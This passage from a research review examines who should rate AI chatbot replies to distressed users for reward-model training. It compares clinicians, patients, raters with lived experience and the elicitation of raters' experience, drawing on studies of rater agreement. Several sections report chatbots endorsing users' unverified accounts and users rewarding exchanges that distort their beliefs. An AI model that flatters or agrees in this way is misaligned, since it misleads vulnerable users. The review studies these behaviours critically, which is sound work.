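The distinction matters because different mistakes harm different people. The experts feared missing a threat, but a false alarm harms the teenager whose harmless photo gets marked as aggression. Patton and colleagues mention a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Similarly, a peer supporter who has lost friends to overdose might, because of that experience, want a chatbot to urge emergency help at the slightest sign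 of danger, while the person writing to it wants to talk without anyone calling an ambulance.

The figures for loss are the most relevant to emotional conversations because that label covered grief, trauma and sadness. The students' combined labels for loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' labels, while the correlation between the two experts was only 0.66. The prison card shows that local knowledge can change how a tweet should be read, but overall the trained students found much the same grief as the experts. The strongest evidence from Chicago concerns threats, and recognizing a threat depends more on local signs than recognizing sadness does.

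### Patients and clinicians after the same consultation

Medical researchers can ask the recipient, which the Chicago team could not do. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020) covers 41 consultations in the Netherlands between women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists. After each consultation, the patient and the oncologist both scored how much empathy the oncologist had shown, from 0 to 100. The patients' average was 85 and the oncologists' was 62. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.12, so an oncologist's score was almost no help in predicting the patient's.

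The patients' scores were also the ones that went along with how they were doing. Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and less distressed afterwards, and more satisfied. The oncologists' scores had no significant relationship with any of these. (A patient who already feels calm may rate the doctor more kindly, so the empathy didn't necessarily cause the calm.)

Larger studies have found a similar gap. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* covers 945 patients and 51 doctors, and found no correlation between the doctors' ratings of their own empathy and the patients' ratings of it. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* compared scores from 86 trainee doctors and 566 patients in Brazil. It found no correlation between the total scores, and only one weak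 correlation on a narrower part of the scales.

The cancer patients were more generous than their doctors, but patients can also be less generous. Hoffstädt and colleagues cite a large hospital study in which 78% of clinicians but only 54% of patients thought medical encounters involved enough empathy. A developer therefore couldn't get the patients' view by raising or lowering clinicians' ratings by a fixed amount.

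All of this seems to favour asking people with first-hand experience, but in most of these studies the clinicians were rating themselves, which people don't always do accurately. Clinicians might do better when scoring someone else's reply, though there is some evidence against this. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' perceptions of empathy predicted the success of therapy better than ratings by either the therapist or an outside observer.

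The other gap is more serious for the proposal. The patients in these studies were the recipients themselves, whereas a rater with lived experience only resembles the recipient. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (2025) suggests how much that difference could matter. It compared how young people in treatment for mental health problems or addiction and their therapists rated the alliance, or working relationship, between them. When a client reported an unusually strong alliance, the therapist was barely more likely to report one too (a correlation of 0.14, not significant).

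A client's own view of the relationship with their therapist was related to the outcome, but therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances did not have better results than other therapists. So even when young people had similar problems and saw the same therapist, their ratings were a poor guide to whether treatment would work for another client. Raters with lived experience are further removed, since they have usually never met the recipient or received the reply as an answer to a problem of their own.

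### The same AI replies, judged by both sides

Recent studies of AI replies more closely resemble the rating task, because patients and professionals read the same text and neither wrote it. Many compare AI answers with those of human professionals. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) pooled 13 comparisons and found that raters scored ChatGPT's empathy about two points higher on a ten-point scale. The raters were proxies for the patients. But a later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), found a similarly large advantage, which was consistent whether patients, clinicians or third parties did the rating.

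If that is right, the choice of rater makes little difference when one answer is clearly warmer than the other. Many of the comparisons used to train a reward model are closer. In the relapse case, both replies are kind, and the disagreement is over what help the person needs.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) paired therapists' answers to 90 questions posted on a public counselling site with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers without telling them that some came from AI. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. About 71% of the adults had some experience of therapy, but they had not necessarily faced the problems described in the questions.

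Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, ran a similar blind test in Norway with 123 school students aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals who answer young people's questions on a government website. Each person rated GPT-4's answer and a professional's answer to two questions, on whether it acknowledged the writer's feelings, fitted the question, was clear and was useful. No difference between the two groups' scores was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although the students' higher ratings of the usefulness of GPT-4's answers came very close (p = .013, against a threshold of .0125). With only 31 professionals, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

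The two groups differed more in their written comments. When explaining what they liked, 43% of the students praised ChatGPT's concrete advice, compared with 26% of the professionals. The professionals were more likely to mention warmth and support (81% against 50%) and to complain that an answer was too long or too factual. These students might well have chosen the plan in the relapse case.

This counts against the assumption that people more like the recipient will prefer acknowledgement to advice, but the students resembled the recipients mainly in age. Skjuve and colleagues did not select them for having any condition, and left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect them. The students were also in a classroom and presumably calm, which makes a list of suggestions easier to like.

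The clearest disagreement between people with a condition and doctors comes from physical medicine. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (2025) had physicians and patients with inflammatory bowel disease rate the same answers from ChatGPT and doctors. Both groups considered ChatGPT's answers more complete and saw no difference in overall quality. The patients rated the doctors' answers as more empathetic but ChatGPT's as more accurate. The physicians saw no difference in empathy and rated the doctors' answers as more accurate.

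The patients may have noticed a coldness in ChatGPT's answers that the physicians missed. The physicians are more likely to be right about accuracy, even though clinicians disagree with one another, as psychiatrists often do. A developer could therefore ask people with lived experience how a reply feels, but not whether its medical content is correct.

Patients can also be demanding judges of content. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy about 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. For messages that only asked for information, the panel trusted both about equally.

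Some researchers have tried to get the patient's view without recruiting patients. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) had two people decide whether each medical question in a dataset called for an empathetic reply. They chose raters with no clinical background, one with a degree in computer science and the other in linguistics, arguing that patients and clinicians often judge empathy differently and that clinicians tend to overlook emotional cues. Although this avoids the clinician's habits, it doesn't supply the patient's experience. The raters disagreed about whether warmth or concern was called for on about a quarter of the 1,296 questions.

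Real patients also disagree about how well chatbots understand them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) reports ratings from 185 people who were seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital and had used chatbots for their mental health. On average, they rated how emotionally understood they had felt at 54 out of 100, but their answers varied more on this question than on the other four, with some feeling well understood and others hardly at all. A developer who recruited raters from that hospital would still have to decide which of those patients a reply should suit.

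## The case for clinical training over personal experience

People who prefer clinically trained raters can accept that patients know best whether they felt understood. They object that feeling understood is a poor target for training a chatbot, because a reply can comfort someone and still leave them worse off. Psychologists call one form of this between friends co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over the same grievance and come away feeling close but more upset. Chatbot users may not notice the problem either. In the Claude conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges likely to distort their beliefs or actions.

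Signs of danger are also easy to miss. In the relapse case, the person has been drinking and feels that eight months of sobriety now count for nothing. A clinician would probably want to ask about suicide, since drinking and hopelessness both raise the risk. A rater who is six years sober may have felt the same after a relapse and recovered, so they may mistake the message for an ordinary bad night.

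Relying on personal history can also skew ratings. Someone who stopped drinking after a blunt talking-to may rate blunt replies highly, while someone who nearly gave up on recovery because of one may rate them poorly. Neither reaction has much to do with the person writing to the chatbot. Clinical training is supposed to replace such reactions with a standard that any trained rater can apply to any user.

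If this is right, trained raters should notice things that others miss, and they should agree with one another. There is some evidence on both points, and it is better on the first.

### What professionals saw in peer supporters' conversations

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each spent about half an hour typing to a simulated client, a student played by GPT-4o who was anxious about grades and drifting apart from friends. After each client message, GPT-4o also suggested three replies that the peer supporter could use, rewrite or ignore, and nine of the twelve used some of them. A clinical psychologist, four counsellors and a medical social worker then each watched two recorded conversations and commented on the replies.

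The two groups differed most over advice. The peer supporters generally thought they had avoided giving it, but the professionals saw them giving it too early, in both short and long conversations. One peer supporter described trying to make the client feel "like they are in it together", but the counsellor who watched that conversation thought it resembled coaching.

The professionals also noticed peer supporters assuming things the client had not said. One peer supporter wrote "I am just like you too" and mentioned talking to other people about worries, which the reviewer thought didn't fit how low the client seemed. Another took the client's agreement as a sign of progress, but the reviewer suspected the client was agreeing to please. A third tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow, in replies so stilted that the reviewer asked whether a real peer supporter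 had written them. In 10 of the 12 conversations, the professionals thought the messages were too demanding for someone in distress, for example because they asked two questions at once.

The most worrying example was a client who wanted to "escape from all these", which might mean dropping a course or might mean suicide. The professionals thought it a serious failing to move on to solutions without finding out which the client meant. A rater who didn't notice the ambiguity would see nothing wrong with a reply that ignored it.

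The client may not have been in danger, since the researchers' script includes a sample line about wanting to "escape from all these pressures" in a scenario about exams and friendships. But the peer supporter couldn't have known that without asking, so the professionals' criticism is still reasonable. Their complaint about advice is a little weaker, because the script also has the client ask for small steps to take and the volunteer is supposed to suggest some.

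The study has bigger problems as evidence about raters with lived experience. Peer support programmes in Singapore don't always require lived experience, so some of the twelve participants may have had none. They were also writing replies in real time, with suggestions from a language model, and people can often spot a mistake in someone else's message that they would make themselves. Only one professional reviewed each conversation, which makes it hard to tell a professional standard from a personal preference.

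Sim and colleagues point out that peer supporters may regard practical advice and talking about oneself as ordinary kindness, and that the study had no real client who could say what helped, so they do not treat the professionals as the final authority. The professionals did not reject personal experience altogether. The reviewer who disliked "I am just like you too" praised another peer supporter for drawing on their own ways of coping without taking over the conversation.

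### Replies that comfort and replies that agree

*What Users Cannot See* tests more directly whether people can like a reply for the wrong reasons. It scores replies on three kinds of behaviour. "Soothe" means offering comfort, such as acknowledging that tonight sounds awful. "Reframe" means offering another way to see the situation, such as saying that one night does not cancel eight months. "Endorse" means agreeing with the person's own account of what happened or who is to blame. If the person who relapsed added that their sister only calls to check up on them, "She clearly doesn't trust you" would count as Endorse, because it states as fact something the chatbot cannot know.

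In the first of three studies, GPT-5.6 answered nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the answers. Both roles made the answers more soothing. Compared with the ordinary answers, the therapist answers reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend answers reframed less and endorsed more. These shifts were modest, with endorsement rising by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the friend answers and falling by about a tenth in the therapist answers. The friend answers mostly agreed more readily with the poster's view of other people's motives and faults, and they were no more heated than the ordinary ones.

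The second study mainly checked the AI scoring. The two raters from a counselling programme coded their 60 answers without knowing which role had produced them, and the AI scores matched the average of the two raters' scores reasonably well.

In the third study, 94 US adults each read one post and its three answers. They looked for the same behaviours using a simplified version of the coding scheme, and rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend answers averaged 2.87, the therapist answers 2.78 and the ordinary ones 2.73. The difference between friend and therapist was well inside the margin the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no difference. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings like these would therefore do little to steer the chatbot away from endorsement.

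The untrained raters often missed endorsement even when they were looking for it. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked, or 60%, compared with 86% for soothing. With only 30 instances, the true figure for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

This is good evidence that asking people which reply they find helpful is not enough. It is weaker evidence for clinical training, because the trained raters had trouble with endorsement too. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 on Soothe but only 0.40 on Endorse. The study also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and some endorsement is deserved. For example, a person whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that it was unfair.

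This study tested only the effect of lacking training, not of lacking relevant experience. The 94 adults were not chosen for any lived experience, and they were judging replies to strangers. Someone in recovery might be quicker than either group to notice a chatbot going along with an excuse, having once made the same excuse.

### How to measure agreement

A shared standard is useful only if people trained in it apply it consistently. The simplest measure of this is how often two raters reach the same verdict, but it can overstate their consistency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged replies as desirable or undesirable agreed 71–77% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, they would often agree by chance. If each clinician called 70% of replies desirable at random, without reading them, two clinicians would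 still agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the replies.

Researchers therefore usually report how far raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\text{agreement beyond chance} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Correcting the observed agreement of 74% for chance agreement of 58% gives (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. The 58% depends on an invented figure, but OpenAI describes its clinicians' agreement as only "fair". Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the most common measures in this research, both correct for chance in roughly this way. A common rule of thumb is not to rely on labels with an alpha below 0.67. A score below zero means that raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

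For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies, from 0 if the scores depend entirely on who was rating to 1 if every difference reflects a better or worse reply. By a common guideline, anything under 0.40 is poor.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, put clinical agreement to a demanding test. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four AI models had written to invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis. They scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session in which they went through the scales and practised together. This table gives the intraclass correlation for each quality and each psychiatrist's average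 score:

| Quality | Agreement | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
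| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every quality and was 0.27 across all of them, so only about a quarter of the variation in the scores came from differences between the replies.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. On replies to messages about suicidal thoughts, a typical score was 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' average. The figure was almost identical for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. The pattern is probably real, but a gap of about 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale.

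The paper's more important claim is that the disagreement was systematic. Rater A scored higher than Rater C on 52% of the ratings and lower on only 15%, whereas careless mistakes would push scores up about as often as down. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the reply explained the AI's limits. When Rater A gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. As a result, alpha for this quality fell to −0.20, which is worse than chance.

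In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists could explain their scores. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. In the relapse case, Rater A might pass both replies, Rater B might prefer whichever one kept the person talking, and Rater C might mark both down because neither includes that reminder.

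Averaging does not settle a disagreement like this, because a 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C become a 3, a score neither thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because at least one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

That may be too pessimistic. The rating guide gave a 2 for boundaries to replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to replies that stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply with no disclaimer that sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. Rater C seems to have gone by the disclaimer and Rater A by the referral. Asking about the two separately might have removed much of the gap, although the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

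In the rating guide, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's high scores indicate that this psychiatrist considered the replies safer than the other psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that Rater C saw the most harm, which would fit with Rater C's strictness on everything else. The guide's definition undermines this picture of a consistently severe psychiatrist. The average scores also show that the psychiatrists thought most replies were fairly safe. When replies differ little, the intraclass correlation tends to be low even if raters are seldom far apart. Because nobody rated the same reply twice, some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistency in individual psychiatrists' scoring.

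The kind of systematic difference also matters for training a reward model. If Rater C gave every reply one point less than Rater A, both would still prefer the same reply in any pair, so Rater C's strictness would do no damage. But Rater B's concern for warmth and Rater C's concern for disclaimers can lead them to choose different replies, and the interviews suggest that at least some of the disagreement is of this kind.

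The psychiatrists also brought something personal to the task, from their training and practice and perhaps from their own lives. But a developer who hired Rater B would still get a different chatbot from one who hired Rater C.

### Recognising danger and judging what helps

Clinicians can agree much better when the questions are narrower. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, some of whom were suicidal. Three clinicians rated each conversation using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk, and whether it gave details of a crisis service. The answers determined whether the chatbot's behaviour in each of five areas counted as best practice,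 suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant.

Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, compared with about 28% expected by chance. The published alpha is 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The form probably explains much of the difference from the three psychiatrists. Raters can more easily agree on whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line than on how severe the harm from a reply might be. The clinicians also had more in common, since they all worked for the company that built the test. They received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, they were unanimous on only three quarters of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

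*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern outside crises. Three experts judged 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. They agreed well on whether the helper gave advice (kappa of 0.69 and 0.77 in two sets of conversations) and on whether the helper encouraged the person to say more (0.69). They agreed much less on whether the helper communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

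However, the experts agreed fairly well on one question, whether a reply would make the person feel understood. Their agreement doesn't show they were right, because three calm experts can share the same wrong guess about someone in distress. The oncologists in Hoffstädt and colleagues' study similarly misjudged how their patients saw them.

The case for training is therefore strongest for recognising danger, and even there it is partly a case for good rules. An AI model that filled in the same form as Bentley and colleagues' clinicians matched their majority verdict with an alpha of 0.81. If a language model can apply the rules that well, a peer supporter with some practice probably could too, although the study did not test this. Clinical knowledge matters most when somebody has to decide what belongs on the form. (The company also took comments on it from people with lived experience.)

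Training helps clinicians much less in predicting who will come to harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Clinicians can reliably judge when to ask about suicide, and a developer can write that knowledge down and teach it.

Judging whether a reply feels helpful is different, because there is no comparable set of rules to teach. "There's no blood test for a good response," Rater B said. A clinician can offer an informed opinion, but it may be no closer to what the recipient would find helpful than the opinion of someone who has been through a relapse.

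Clinical training may help raters spot endorsement, which requires attention to what a reply claims as well as to its tone. But whether the person deserved the agreement often depends on facts that no rater has.

Trained raters might well agree that a reply to the person who relapsed should check whether they are safe. Only the question does this, which is a good reason to reject the plan as written. But if the developer added a safety check to the plan, the raters would still have to decide whether somebody craving a drink at two in the morning could use a list.

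## The case for drawing out experience in any rater

Some researchers would leave recruitment as it is and change what raters do just before they label. They reason that a rater's past can only affect a label if the rater is thinking about it. Someone six years sober, hurrying through their fortieth conversation of the afternoon, may pick the plan in the relapse case without recalling their own relapses. A recruitment form about alcohol would miss a rater who never had a drinking problem but went back to smoking after eight months, and who may know very well how it feels when a whole effort suddenly counts for nothing. Elicitation, or asking raters to recall such experiences before they label, could in principle help both raters.

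Drawing out raters' experience doesn't remove the privacy problem, since a written account of someone's worst year is at least as sensitive as a ticked box on a form.

### Whether experience needs drawing out

There is some evidence that talking about their own past changes how people respond to a stranger. In *Eliciting Empathy for Adults in Chronic Pain through Autobiographical Memory Sharing* (Bluck, Baron and colleagues, 2013), 80 students read an account of a morning with chronic pain and rated their empathy for the writer. Some then spent seven minutes describing a time when they had been in pain, while others retold the account. A second study, with 91 people, replaced the retelling with a film scene about someone in pain. Across the two studies, empathy appeared to rise after people described their own pain, but not after the other tasks. The students' own pain had been fairly ordinary,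 which supports the idea that people outside the target group have experience to draw on. But they were rating their own feelings, and feeling more empathy for someone doesn't necessarily mean understanding better what that person needs.

Experience may also come to mind without prompting. Meconi, Linde‐Domingo and colleagues (2021), in *EEG and fMRI evidence for autobiographical memory reactivation in empathy*, asked 28 students how much empathy they felt for people in various situations, some of which matched an event from the student's own life. On a six-point scale, the students rated their empathy 0.77 points higher for people in situations they had been through, and a second group of 28 rated it 0.36 points higher. Brain recordings from the first group suggested that the memory returned as the students prepared to answer, although the task did not ask them to remember anything. The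 signal was faint. Software could distinguish the two kinds of situation at best 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The students had described these events to the researchers during screening, which may have made them fresher in their minds. If so, a recruiter who questions applicants in detail about their history, as Vowels and colleagues did, is already drawing out some of their experience.

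A general pool can contain the experience a developer wants. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes chatbot interviews with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The chatbot asked what an AI should consider when answering a difficult question, and drew on choices from people's own lives. Sixty people mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", ranked first when the researchers used a method that follows chains of votes about which value is wiser, but slightly lower in a plain count of votes. So a developer can draw out experience from an unscreened pool and then lose it when combining the answers.

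### An experiment with 104 raters

Munir and colleagues ran the most direct test, in their study of hate speech. Each of their 104 raters labelled ten short posts on immigration (56 raters), religion (24) or gender and sexuality (24). Half of the raters had direct experience of the topic they labelled.

The researchers used invented posts that contained no slurs and could pass as ordinary opinion. Someone with experience of the topic might read them differently. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Raters scored each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained the score in at least 50 words, and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their own identity or experience felt.

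Before labelling, 60 of the raters went through elicitation. They first read a short story on their topic. In the one about religion, a bakery posts a photo celebrating a minority holiday, a local figure accuses it of erasing the town's culture, and a boycott begins. Supporters then queue round the block to buy pastries. After the story, a language model interviewed the rater for up to five turns, asking one question at a time and building on the previous answer. It asked about the rater's life rather than their opinions, with questions on topics such as where they grew up, money and work, race, disability, and how close they were to the people affected. If an answer was very short, it asked for a specific memory. Finally, a model turned the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the rater could reread while labelling. The other 44 raters had no story, conversation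 or account.

Recruiting for lived experience made the posts feel more relevant to the raters (3.38 against 2.97), but did not significantly change how harmful they found them (p = .61). Drawing out raters' experience raised both scores, relevance from 2.94 to 3.35 and harm from 2.78 to 3.12. The increase in harm ratings was 0.40 points among raters without the relevant experience and 0.28 among those with it.

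The written explanations suggest why. Munir and colleagues examined 240 of them, from 24 raters. Raters recruited as lacking the experience mentioned some aspect of their own lives in 10% of explanations without elicitation and 48% after it. Among raters recruited as having the experience, the share rose from 37% to 57%. The experience they mentioned was often not one the study had screened for. In the gender study, for example, people without the screened experience drew on their social class and the region where they grew up. This is good evidence that recruitment forms overlook things raters find relevant, although it comes from six people in each group. A rater could also be wrong to think their upbringing is relevant to a post about gender.

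Elicitation didn't always keep raters thinking about their experience, either. About 44% of the explanations they wrote afterward had no detectable connection to the accounts they had given. Those explanations relied on the rater's own position hardly more often than explanations from people who had skipped elicitation. Two of the twelve raters who went through elicitation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

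The extra steps made the median session about eight minutes longer (51.4 minutes, compared with 43.8). That is a small addition if a rater goes on to label hundreds of conversations.

### Where raters moved apart

The overall averages don't show the large differences between types of post. This table gives the average scores without and with elicitation. Munir and colleagues published all of them except the harm scores for immigration, which are calculated from the overall averages.

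| Type of post | Number of posts | Relevance to rater | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 10 | 3.26 → 3.36 | about 2.75 → 3.09 |
| Religion | 6 | 2.89 → 3.47 | 2.53 → 3.33 |
| More than one topic | 8 | 2.60 → 3.27 | 2.91 → 3.27 |
| Gender | 6 | 2.54 → 3.28 | 2.94 → 2.88 |

On religion, elicited raters were harsher as a group and about as divided as before. On gender, they found the posts much more relevant, but their average harm rating hardly changed. What changed was the spread. Munir and colleagues measured this with entropy, which depends on the share $p_k$ of raters who choose each point on the scale:

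$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same score and about 2.32 if all five scores are equally common. If six raters give a post a 2 and six give it a 4, the average is 3, the same as if all twelve had given it a 3, but the entropy is 1 instead of 0. On the gender posts, entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11, more than on any other type of post.

Munir and colleagues take this to mean that elicitation pushed raters in opposite directions. One of these posts reads "I believe women. I also believe due process. These shouldn't be mutually exclusive." Depending on their memories, raters could hear that as a familiar way of dismissing a victim or as plain fairness. But each rater labelled the posts only once, so the study didn't observe anyone changing their ratings. The elicited group was more divided than a different group of twelve people, and with groups that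 small, some of the gap may be luck.

Munir and colleagues welcome the disagreement because they want datasets to preserve the range of readings. That suits research on how people read hate speech, but a developer training a reward model usually needs one score per reply. If the developer averages the ratings, the opposite shifts on gender cancel out. The general rise on religion would also matter little, because harsher raters can still prefer the same reply. Elicitation would change what a chatbot learns if it led most raters to switch their preference from the plan to the question, or the reverse. The experiment did not include pairs of replies, so it could not show such a switch.

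### Other explanations for the harsher ratings

The sample is small, so the estimates are imprecise. Based on the published p-value of .029, the true effect of elicitation on harm ratings could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.65 points. The raters recruited for experience gave harm ratings about 0.13 points higher than the others. If this estimate is equally precise, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.43, so recruitment might matter as much as elicitation does. The difference between gains of 0.40 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that elicitation works better on people without the experience.

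Raters may also take elicitation as a hint about the answer the researchers want. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on their background and a story about prejudice could reasonably guess that they are supposed to find prejudice in the posts. Munir and colleagues reply that a hint would make raters agree more, whereas entropy rose overall from 1.88 to 2.05.

That reply is only partly convincing. Without elicitation, raters called posts "not harmful" 23.2% of the time and "clearly harmful" only 9.5% of the time. With it, both figures were 17.3%. A nudge towards harm can therefore raise entropy just by getting raters to choose "clearly harmful" more often. The gender posts are better evidence that raters weren't following a hint, because a hint that a post is harmful should have raised the average rating.

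A bigger problem is that only the elicited raters read a story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recalling one's own life from the effect of reading about a boycott. The story about religion featured open hostility to a minority holiday, and harm ratings rose most on religion. The story about gender had students complaining on both sides, and ratings on gender spread out. This pattern may be a coincidence. A fairer comparison group would have read the same story and then talked about something else, much as Bluck and colleagues kept their comparison groups thinking about someone in pain.

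The language model may also have added something of its own. When the researchers checked twelve of the first-person accounts against the conversations, five contained something the rater's words didn't support. A rater who rereads such an account while labelling is partly reading the model's version of their past.

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having raters do the reflecting themselves. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of adverts for a job and a beauty product, then marked the passages that had affected them and noted which parts of their identity were involved. One had called the job advert "very fair" but reconsidered after noticing that it asked for native English speakers. Others wrote a single word or something irrelevant, which the researchers interpret as a way of withdrawing from a demanding task. Recalling painful events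 for work can also be a strain. The study had no comparison group, so a second reading alone might have prompted the same change of mind.

### Whether harsher means more accurate

Raters whose experience was drawn out did not necessarily notice harm that the others had missed. In other research, giving raters more to think about has made them more lenient. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. This was an improvement, because they had been mistaking a dialect for rudeness. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of this research, warns that prompts of this kind can also reinforce a rater's prejudices.

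Even a real experience can leave it unclear whose judgment is wrong. In the experiments for *What Constitutes Torture?*, people feeling a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely than others to call the method torture. That difference alone could mean that people in pain overestimate the harm, that comfortable people underestimate it, or both.

The posts were invented and had no real targets, so Munir and colleagues could not compare the ratings with those of the people targeted. The closest substitute is the ratings from people with direct experience of the topic. Without elicitation, these raters gave an average harm rating of 2.88, and the other raters gave 2.68. With elicitation, the other raters' average was 3.08. Measured against 2.88, they went from 0.20 points too lenient to 0.20 points too harsh. These are small differences between small groups, and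 raters with experience also became harsher after elicitation, averaging 3.16. Still, these figures are not evidence that elicitation brought anyone's ratings closer to those of the people the posts were about.

A proper test would compare raters' labels with the writers' own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had strangers label the same posts. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 for matching the writer's labels, where 1 is a perfect match, and strangers who differed from the writer scored 0.28. Researchers could repeat this while drawing out experience in half of the strangers. Their scores could rise or fall, since dwelling on one's own reaction can lower accuracy.

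Results on hate speech may also not carry over to distress or addiction. A post about immigration has many readers and affects a rater who is a migrant, whereas a reply in a crisis has one reader, whose needs that night may be nothing like the rater's. A rater who has just written about their own relapse could easily project and choose the reply they would have wanted. The former smoker may understand the shame in the relapse message but miss the danger, because going back to cigarettes rarely puts anyone at risk the same night.

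The hot–cold empathy gap also limits elicitation. Describing a craving doesn't make a person feel it as strongly again, so a vivid written account may make raters more confident than they should be.

### The recruiters' reply

Lived experience was found to make no difference to harm ratings, but people who favour recruiting for it can reasonably reply that two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree about nearly every post. If one group rates two posts 2 and 4, and another rates them 4 and 2, both average 3.

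This happens with real raters. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that raters with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. In a dataset with many posts of both kinds, these tendencies could offset each other and leave the raters' average looking ordinary. Munir and colleagues compare the average harm ratings of raters with and without lived experience, which would miss a pattern like this.

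Recruiters can also object that the study counted any woman as having direct experience of gender and sexuality, even for a post insisting that there are only two genders, which a transgender rater would have more reason to take personally. Some raters were also misclassified at recruitment, most of them in the religion study, where five of the twelve recruited as lacking direct experience actually had it. Both problems would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

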